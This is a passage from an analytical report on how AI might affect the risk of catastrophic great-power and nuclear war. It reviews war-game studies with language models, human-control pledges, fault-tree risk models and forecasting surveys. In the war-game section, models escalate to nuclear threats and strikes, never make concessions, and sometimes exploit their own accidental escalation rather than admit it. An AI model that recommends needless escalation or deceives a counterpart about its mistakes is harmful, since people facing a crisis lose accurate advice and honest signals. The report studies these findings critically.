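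Kempkey and colleagues think AI is somewhat likely to make all three of these terms worse. Cheap drones let a great power join a war without sending many soldiers. Autonomous weapons might attack another great power's forces by mistake, and fake videos could make it harder for leaders to work out what has happened. A great power also can't deny responsibility as easily if its software chooses its ally's targets. But AI could improve early warning and communication, as in the table's last row. Kempkey and colleagues are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size, which they say may be small.

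History partly supports the sceptics. Kempkey and her co-authors count dozens of wars in which the superpowers backed opposite sides during the Cold War, and none led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They argue that the risk was high and that leaders contained it, often barely. In 58 cases where a great power had promised to defend an ally, for example, the promise failed to deter an attacker about 41% of the time. States can also fight through others to avoid a larger war. Russia used local forces in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO worsened sharply only when Russia invaded openly in 2022.

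But the count is zero only if we ignore China, which fought the United States in Korea after a war between Koreans drew both in. One case among dozens is enough to take this route seriously. Kempkey and her co-authors consider the South China Sea the most acute case today, because a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could oblige the United States to defend its ally.

### War games with language models

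An AI that advises leaders in such crises might recommend escalation. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional countries while another model described the consequences of their decisions. All five models sometimes escalated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common and that nuclear strikes were rare outliers. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. In another 2024 game, about a US-China crisis, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive.

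Those models are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each game, two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, and privately chose an action that could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first.

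The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only descriptions. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one, and told only the player that had made the move that the change was unintended.

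In about 650 moves, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest move was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of a nuclear strike in 17% of its games and lost all four against other models. With one, it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight. Claude won less often with a deadline, taking two of six games against other models compared with all six when games were open-ended. All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice by escalating GPT-5.2's moves when it had chosen less extreme ones.

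Payne concedes that the deadline may not explain all of this, because those games also had more frightening stories. In one, the player was told that its opponent might launch a nuclear attack within hours. Even so, a model that seems cautious in one test may not be cautious in another.

### What the 95% counts

In Payne's paper, the models on both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games (20 of 21), and what the paper calls tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95%. News reports cited the 95% figure but disagreed about whether it meant threats or actual use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats in its headline and to use in a quotation from Payne.

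The figure for nuclear use counts every move with a value of 450 or more, including two, at 850 and 950, that are only threats to destroy cities. The accident rule could also turn a threat into a strike. A model therefore deliberately fired a nuclear weapon in at most 20 of the games, and perhaps in several fewer. Such use was still common, and in King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, Payne writes that battlefield nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all the games.

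The 95% is the share of games in which either player reached 450 at least once, so AI Frontiers is wrong to say that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". Payne lists 28 moves at that level that were followed by another turn. The final turns of 21 games could add at most 42 more, so at most about 11% of all moves were at that level.

### Why the models escalated

Payne's scoring rewards escalation. The player who makes the more aggressive move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough gain wins the game. A player who concedes loses territory. The scoring does not penalize a winner for killing millions of people. A model that tries to win should therefore almost never make concessions, so the lack of concessions is weaker evidence about its values than it seems.

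The prompts also encourage escalation. In one scenario, the models were told that backing down would lead allies to defect, and in another, that the side that struck first would probably survive. Human players might also use nuclear weapons under these rules, but Payne had none for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives people and models the same instructions in four simulated crises, but its human players are business students, not experienced leaders.

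The models may also have learned from an unrepresentative set of texts. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games can teach us about language models but not about how people would behave in a crisis.

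Two tests from August 2026 show how much a test's design matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in what the prompt described as a strategy game. Launching a nuclear weapon always won, the opponent couldn't retaliate, and the prompt never mentioned casualties. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. All three studies tested GPT-5.2.

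| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it chose or reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long game against another model | 64% of games, including some threats and accidents |
| Touchent | One move, already winning, no retaliation possible | 100% of runs in English |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advice to a real country, five options | Under 2% of answers |

The percentages are not directly comparable because some count games, some count runs and some count answers. But the same model can appear aggressive or cautious depending on the task. Jensen's test is the closest to how a government might use a model, and its results are the most reassuring about nuclear use. They are less reassuring about threats, which the models recommended in 8% to 22% of answers to questions about escalation.

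It also found that the advice was unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though the gap may partly reflect real differences in policy.

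In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched more often in English than in Japanese. When it was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. When the game was level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. Most of the other companies' models launched nearly every time in every language.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with, so experts might disagree just as often. But a leader who consults several experts can see that they disagree, while one who asks a model once gets a single confident answer. An adviser's office could at least ask the model the question many times, in different ways, and report how much the answers vary.

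### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this principle in November 2024, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. Their agreement is not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. In the United States, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human role in nuclear decisions, though a later Congress could change it.

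AI Frontiers suggests that Biden and Xi agreed so easily to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons because neither had ever considered giving up that control. That seems right, and it limits what the promise can achieve. A state could keep it while using AI to detect attacks, advise its president and command thousands of drones.

Donald Trump and Xi went further in 2026, at least in what officials said. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, but Voice of America reported that no written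 statement after the talks mentioned it. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

An unwritten promise to keep humans involved in decisions can be read in many ways. A person who approves each target is involved, but so is one who switches on a swarm of drones and lets them choose targets for a day. Only the first arrangement would do much to prevent a flash war, and only if the person had time to think.

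The incident channel could be more useful than the promises, because it would let one side explain a mistake before the other responds. But it works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The other side also has to believe the message. In Payne's games, players who had escalated by accident sometimes decided to exploit the confusion rather than admit the mistake. A deliberate attacker might also claim that its drones fired without orders. A government making that claim would be more convincing if it also withdrew its other drones, which it can do quickly only if it has planned the withdrawal in advance.

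## How are the chances of catastrophic war estimated, and how good are the estimates?

No state has ever launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, so we can't estimate how likely this is by counting past launches. But we can count false alarms and estimate how often one would get past every check between the sensors and the launch order. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) did this for the United States and Russia in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, using a fault tree, a method that engineers use to estimate how likely a nuclear power station is to fail.

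### From a sensor to a launch order

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to whatever could cause it. If several things must all go wrong, we multiply their probabilities. If the disaster can happen in several separate ways, we add their rates. Suppose that false alarms of kind i happen x_i times a year, and that the checks against them fail with probabilities p_i, q_i and so on. The expected number of accidental wars a year is then

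x = Σ (x_i × p_i × q_i × …),

and the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−xt).

The American checks have three stages:

1. One set of sensors, usually on satellites, reports a possible attack, and operators hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. They held between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983.
2. If a second set of sensors, such as ground radar, seems to confirm the report, officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference. This happened twice a year in three of those years and never in the other four.
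3. If the officers are highly confident that the attack is real, they hold a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president. Depending on where the missiles seem to come from, the president may have half an hour to decide or practically no time at all.

Barrett and colleagues know of no American alarm that reached the third stage, and of only one Russian alarm that reached the equivalent stage. That was in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked to Russian operators like a submarine-launched missile. Russia's leaders considered a nuclear response but decided against it.

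With so few cases, the model uses a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. The rule starts by treating every probability as equally likely. If the event then fails to happen in n opportunities, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). The Norwegian rocket is the only case available, so n = 1 and the rule gives a one in three chance that a leader who receives such a warning will launch. That is probably much too high in calm times, but there is no data for a better estimate.

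The checks are weaker in a crisis. American officers treated intelligence about the enemy's intentions as a third kind of sensor, so in a crisis one false alarm could be enough to convince them of an attack. They might even treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of one. A first-stage alarm is then dangerous if nobody explains it in time. If operators take y minutes on average to explain an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance in the model that the alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is e^(−w/y). With an average of three minutes, for example, cutting the time to decide from twelve minutes to six raises this chance from 2% to 14%.

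Barrett and colleagues drew each uncertain number at random from a plausible range and repeated the calculation 10,000 times. The results averaged a 2% chance of accidental nuclear war per year, with a median of 0.9%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. If we assume leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1%.

About half the estimated risk comes from crises, although the model assumes that crises are rare and short. On average, the two countries spend only about 14 hours a year in one. For so little time to produce a 1% yearly risk, an accidental launch would have to occur in roughly one of every two to five crises like the one over Cuba. That rate seems too high, but we can't rule it out with only one such crisis on record.

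The model is more useful for comparing precautions, because a mistake about how readily leaders would launch affects both of the estimates being compared. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both secretly took their missiles off alert half the time, the median risk would fall to 0.5%.

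### Surveys, tournaments and platforms

A fault tree covers only the routes to war that its makers thought of. Another approach is to ask well-informed people for an overall probability. Many specialists dislike giving numbers, but words can be even more misleading. In 1961, American military chiefs put the chance of success of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba at 30% and described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly took this to mean that success was likely.

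The largest survey of nuclear specialists is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. In a shorter survey of 401 members of the public, the median was 10%.

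In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast the chances of various disasters. One was that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity. This is close to this report's definition of catastrophic war, but it leaves out wars that kill by other means.

Prediction platforms combine forecasts from many people, who can change their answers at any time. About 3,300 forecasters have answered the Metaculus question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* To qualify, a war would have to kill at least 10 million people and involve a large part of the world economy. The combined forecast was 25% in June 2026 and 22% in September.

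Metaculus also has the questions *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war by 2050?* (tetraspace, 2020) and *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Stevens, 2021). In 2022, it asked a small team of professional forecasters about a full-scale nuclear exchange that year, in which the United States and Russia would each launch at least 100 warheads at the other or its allies.

The table compares these forecasts with Clare's estimates and one from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

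| Event | Period | Chance | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US or Russian launch after a false alarm | One year | 2% average, 0.9% median | 2013 | Barrett and colleagues |
| US-Russian exchange, at least 100 warheads each | 2022 | 0.35% | 2022 | Metaculus professionals |
| Any war between great powers | Before 2050 | About 33% | Undated | Clare, for 80,000 Hours |
| War between the US and Russia | Before 2050 | 10% | October 2025 | Stevens' question |
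| Nuclear weapon detonated as an act of war | By 2050 | 25% | November 2025 | tetraspace's question |
| World war that kills at least 10 million | Before 2050 | 22% | September 2026 | Metaculus |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million | By 2045 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 1% | 2024 | Williams and colleagues |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity | By 2050 | Experts 3.4%, superforecasters 1.8% | 2022 | 2022 tournament, in Williams and colleagues |
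| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | Experts 8%, superforecasters 4% | 2022 | 2022 tournament, in Williams and colleagues |
| Existential catastrophe directly due to war | Next century | 0.05% to 2% | Undated | Clare, for 80,000 Hours |
| Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | By 2120 | 0.1% | 2020 | Ord |

### Different questions, different answers

The chances in the table range from 0.05% to 33%, but much of this spread comes from differences in the questions. A single warhead that hit a warship would count as a nuclear detonation in war, yet might kill only a few hundred people. Someone could consistently give a 25% chance to a nuclear detonation in war by 2050, a 3% chance to a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, and a 0.1% chance to one that ends humanity's prospects.

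Estimates also depend on the length of the period they cover. The tournament's experts gave chances of 1% by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100, which all work out to about 0.11% or 0.12% a year.

Two older surveys give similar estimates of the risk of nuclear attack once terrorism is excluded. In 1997, the median expert thought there was a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, or about 0.7% a year. A 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar found a median of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year, but 79% of respondents expected the attacker to be a terrorist group, not a government. If we subtract 79% of that yearly risk, the risk of an attack by a government is about 0.5% a year, slightly less than the 1997 estimate.

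Some of the figures are shares of survey respondents rather than probabilities. Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III?* quotes a 2025 Atlantic Council survey in which 40% of respondents expected a world war within ten years. That doesn't tell us how likely each respondent thought a war was. If those 40% each put the chance at 60% and everyone else put it at 5%, the average estimate would be 27%.

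We can also combine several forecasts and compare the results with the other estimates. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100. In mid-2025, forecasts in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) put the chance that such a catastrophe would be due to nuclear war at 22%, and the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more at 5%. Multiplying the first two probabilities gives a 6.6% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, between the estimates of the two groups in the 2022 tournament. Multiplying all three gives about a 0.3% chance of one that kills nearly everyone, about three times Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war.

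### Where the forecasters really disagree

Some estimates disagree even after we adjust for differences in what they measure. For Clare's 33% and the 22% on Metaculus both to be right, about two thirds of great-power wars would have to kill at least 10 million people, but Clare expects the next one to cause fewer than a million casualties. Metaculus forecasters must expect either more great-power wars than Clare does or much deadlier ones.

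The 22% is also hard to reconcile with the 5% chance experts gave of nuclear weapons killing 10 million people by 2045. For both to be right, more than three quarters of these world wars would have to reach 10 million deaths without nuclear weapons causing that many. This is possible, since conventional weapons killed nearly everyone who died in the Second World War, but such a high share seems unlikely for wars between nuclear-armed states.

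Experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the survey by Williams and colleagues, but their medians differed by a factor of five. Superforecasters have the better record, but most of the evidence for it comes from questions that looked one to six months ahead. A prediction that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right over such a short time, but making that prediction by habit may be less useful over twenty years. Experts know more about the weapons, but people who already think nuclear war is likely may be more inclined to make a career of studying it.

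The medians also don't show how much people within each group disagree. A quarter of the experts gave 18.5% or more, and a quarter gave 1% or less. The average expert forecast must therefore be above 6%, and is probably well above that. If each expert is equally likely to be right, we should use the average instead of the median, because a few high forecasts can add more to the overall risk than many low ones.

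Many of the forecasts are inconsistent even within a single study. Williams and colleagues dropped at least one answer from 50 of their 151 participants because it contradicted the participant's other answers or written reasons. The medians can also be hard to reconcile. The median expert thought there was a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and that an invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 2.3. Together with the overall risk of 5%, this implies that an invasion would account for about two fifths of all the risk. But when the experts were asked which conflict would cause a catastrophe, they typically assigned only 10% to 15% of the probability to one between China and the United States.

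Possible explanations are that the medians come from different people and that an invasion might be a sign that the whole world had become more dangerous. But the estimates from the two groups of superforecasters are inconsistent in a more basic way. The 2022 group gave a 1.8% chance of nuclear weapons killing about 800 million people by 2050, which is about 1.3% for 2024 to 2045. The 2024 group gave only a 1% chance of nuclear weapons killing 10 million people in those years, although this should be more likely.

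Forecasts of specific events can differ even more. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated a Londoner's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

The Carnegie Endowment held three workshops in 2024 with 36 experts and forecasters to look for the causes of such disagreement. Participants considered imaginary crises that each began with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance that a crisis would pass each of several thresholds, starting with another 100 deaths and ending with a nuclear attack on an American state. They could also add routes that skipped some thresholds.

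The researchers found extraordinary uncertainty and concluded that most of it came from real disagreements about how wars escalate rather than from the method. For example, participants disagreed about whether a nuclear alert would come before or after serious fighting. Forecasters who disagree about this need different evidence to change their minds, so the workshops were useful even though they didn't produce a reliable number. The nuclear specialist Peter Scoblic had a similar aim when he reluctantly estimated the odds of nuclear war in an exchange that Scoblic and Rosenberg describe.

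### Forecasts that nobody can score

We can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, but we can't test forecasts of nuclear war this way. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. After 25 years without one, the evidence would favour the lower estimate by only 1.25 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 would take about 250 years without one.

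Barrett and colleagues ran a similar check on their own model. They assumed the warning systems had worked much the same way since 1975, which gave them 37 years without an accidental war. That record is long enough to reject a yearly risk above 8%, but not one of 2% or 0.002%.

Forecasts that depend on a condition are even harder to score, because the condition may never occur. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies thought there was a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew the troops that November, so we will never know whether 50% was reasonable. The estimate still seems to have prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Russia about the consequences of using nuclear weapons.

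Williams and colleagues tried to get earlier feedback by including questions about events before 2026 and 2030. They also asked participants to predict the median expert forecast. In other settings, rewarding people for predicting each other's answers has worked about as well as rewarding them for being right. But if the experts all make the same mistake, the person who best predicts their answers will still get the highest score.

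There have been many more near misses than nuclear wars, but near misses are hard to interpret because each one shows both that something went wrong and that something else stopped it. Under the rule in Barrett and colleagues' model, one serious warning in 37 years that didn't lead to a launch implies a risk of 0.9% a year. Ten such warnings would imply 2.3%, not 9%, because each harmless warning is also evidence that leaders don't launch. Someone who thought the leaders had been lucky would estimate a much higher risk from the same ten warnings.

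People don't even agree on whether an accidental nuclear explosion should raise estimates of the chance of a later catastrophe. In Williams and colleagues' study, about half the experts would raise their estimate, but roughly 15% of participants would lower it, because the shock might lead governments to take more precautions.

### When safeguards fail together

If each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand cases. But suppose one case in ten is a crisis, in which each safeguard fails 55% of the time, compared with 5% otherwise. Each still fails 10% of the time on average, but all three fail together about once in 60 cases. Treating the failures as independent would therefore understate the danger by a factor of about 17.

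Barrett and colleagues avoid part of this mistake by separating crises from calm periods. But they still assume that alarms are no more frequent in a crisis, even though armed forces on alert move more aircraft, ships and missiles, and the other side may misread these movements. They also use American false-alarm data for Russia, whose systems may be less reliable.

Dependence between possible routes to war can also make the overall risk look higher than it is. Kempkey and colleagues examine several ways in which smaller wars could draw in great powers, and point out that one cause, such as the spread of military AI, may contribute to more than one of them. Adding up the probabilities of each route would then count some of the risk twice.

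### Would survivors see the danger?

Another problem is that a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that survivors will therefore underestimate dangers of this kind. The paper is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but the argument also applies to war.

Let P be the chance that a disaster happens in some period, and Q the chance that observers survive it. Among the worlds that still have observers, the share with the disaster in their past is

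PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If a thousand planets each had a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves survivors one time in ten, about 500 would escape it and about 50 would go through it and have survivors. Only 50 of the 550 planets with anyone left would then have a record of the disaster. If their inhabitants pooled their histories, they would put the risk at about 9% instead of 50%. If nobody could survive the disaster, the inhabitants of the remaining planets would find no record of it.

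One objection is that survival is evidence that the danger was small. Suppose someone in 1950 considered two hypotheses equally likely, one that nuclear weapons had a 50% chance of killing everyone by 2026 and the other that they had no chance. This person could sensibly say that if people were still alive in 2026, the safer hypothesis would be twice as likely as the other. It would be odd if the people alive in 2026 had to reject this reasoning just because they couldn't have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point with a story about a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner can't observe being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

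Whether this objection works depends on how we should reason about our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, the dangerous hypothesis loses half its weight because it leaves half as many people in our position, so our survival counts fully as evidence and the shadow disappears. Under the self-sampling assumption, our survival is not evidence for either hypothesis if we compare ourselves only with people who have survived this far and the universe has many planets like ours. Some people would then survive under either hypothesis, so the two would stay equally likely.

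This dispute matters little for wars that leave survivors. Under the formula, the bias can make a danger look smaller by at most a factor of 1/Q. In Metaculus' *If there's a nuclear conflict involving >1,000 detonations, will humanity be extinct*, forecasters gave only a 4% chance of extinction within 50 years of such a war. With a Q of 96%, the bias would be negligible. If we count people instead of planets and assume a famine that kills 60% of humanity, Q is 40% and the danger is underestimated by at most a factor of 2.5, which is small compared with the disagreements among forecasters. For a nuclear war that killed a million people, there would be almost no bias.

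### What if AI doubled the risk?

None of these methods was designed to measure how AI affects the risk of war, but we can calculate how much a given change in that risk would matter. The table starts with a 1% yearly chance of war, close to the yearly rate implied by Metaculus's 22% forecast.

| Effect of AI on the yearly risk | Chance of war within 25 years |
|---|---|
| Halves it | 12% |
| No effect | 22% |
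| Doubles it for only five years | 26% |
| Doubles it after the first ten years | 33% |
| Doubles it throughout | 40% |

A doubling is easy to write down but hard to justify. AI would probably affect some routes to war more than others. If it multiplies the risk from one route by m, and that route accounts for a share s of the total, the total risk is multiplied by

1 + s(m − 1).

For example, if false alarms account for a fifth of the risk, AI would double the total risk only if it made war by false alarm six times as likely.

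The best evidence for such a multiplier would come from measuring the steps in a fault tree. Armed forces could give AI to some warning crews, leave others with their old equipment, and plant false alarms to see which crews catch more of them. They could also record how many alarms reach senior commanders, how much time is left when they do, and how often drones have dangerous encounters with a rival's ships. Most of these data would be secret, and the United States stopped publishing even its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s.

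The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and Metaculus have written forecasting questions about some of these steps. One is whether the United States or China will have built a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028. The answer will be judged by what is public in 2038, so forecasters may have to wait ten years to learn even a simple fact about the near future.

Williams and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They asked how much the risk of nuclear catastrophe would fall if the five original nuclear powers assessed the risks of AI in their nuclear command systems and stopped using the riskiest models there. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster 7%. If the policy worked perfectly, these answers would imply that AI in command systems makes a catastrophe about 1.25 times as likely according to the experts, and 1.08 times according to the superforecasters.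 The true multipliers could be higher, since participants may have doubted that the policy would work. The answers also cover only one use of AI and date from 2024, before the largest recent advances. The median participant said their forecast would not change if missile submarines became easier to detect, which suggests that they weren't very worried about AI helping a first strike.

Some forecasts are about what happens after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In October 2025, 34 forecasters gave a 30% chance of "yes" to *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?*, a Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024). That same month, 60 forecasters gave an 8% chance to Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, down from 10% in 2024. If both groups are right, a world war within five years of AGI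 is much less likely than a failure of deterrence.

The 8% can't be compared directly with the 22% for 2050, because the two forecasts cover different periods. If the 8% covers only the five years after AGI, it amounts to 1.7% a year, about one and a half times the annual rate implied by the 22%. But the wording could also include a war that starts before AGI. If the 8% covers twelve years in all, it amounts to 0.7% a year, which is below the rate implied by the 22%. So we can't tell from these forecasts whether the forecasters expect AI to raise or lower the risk of a world war.
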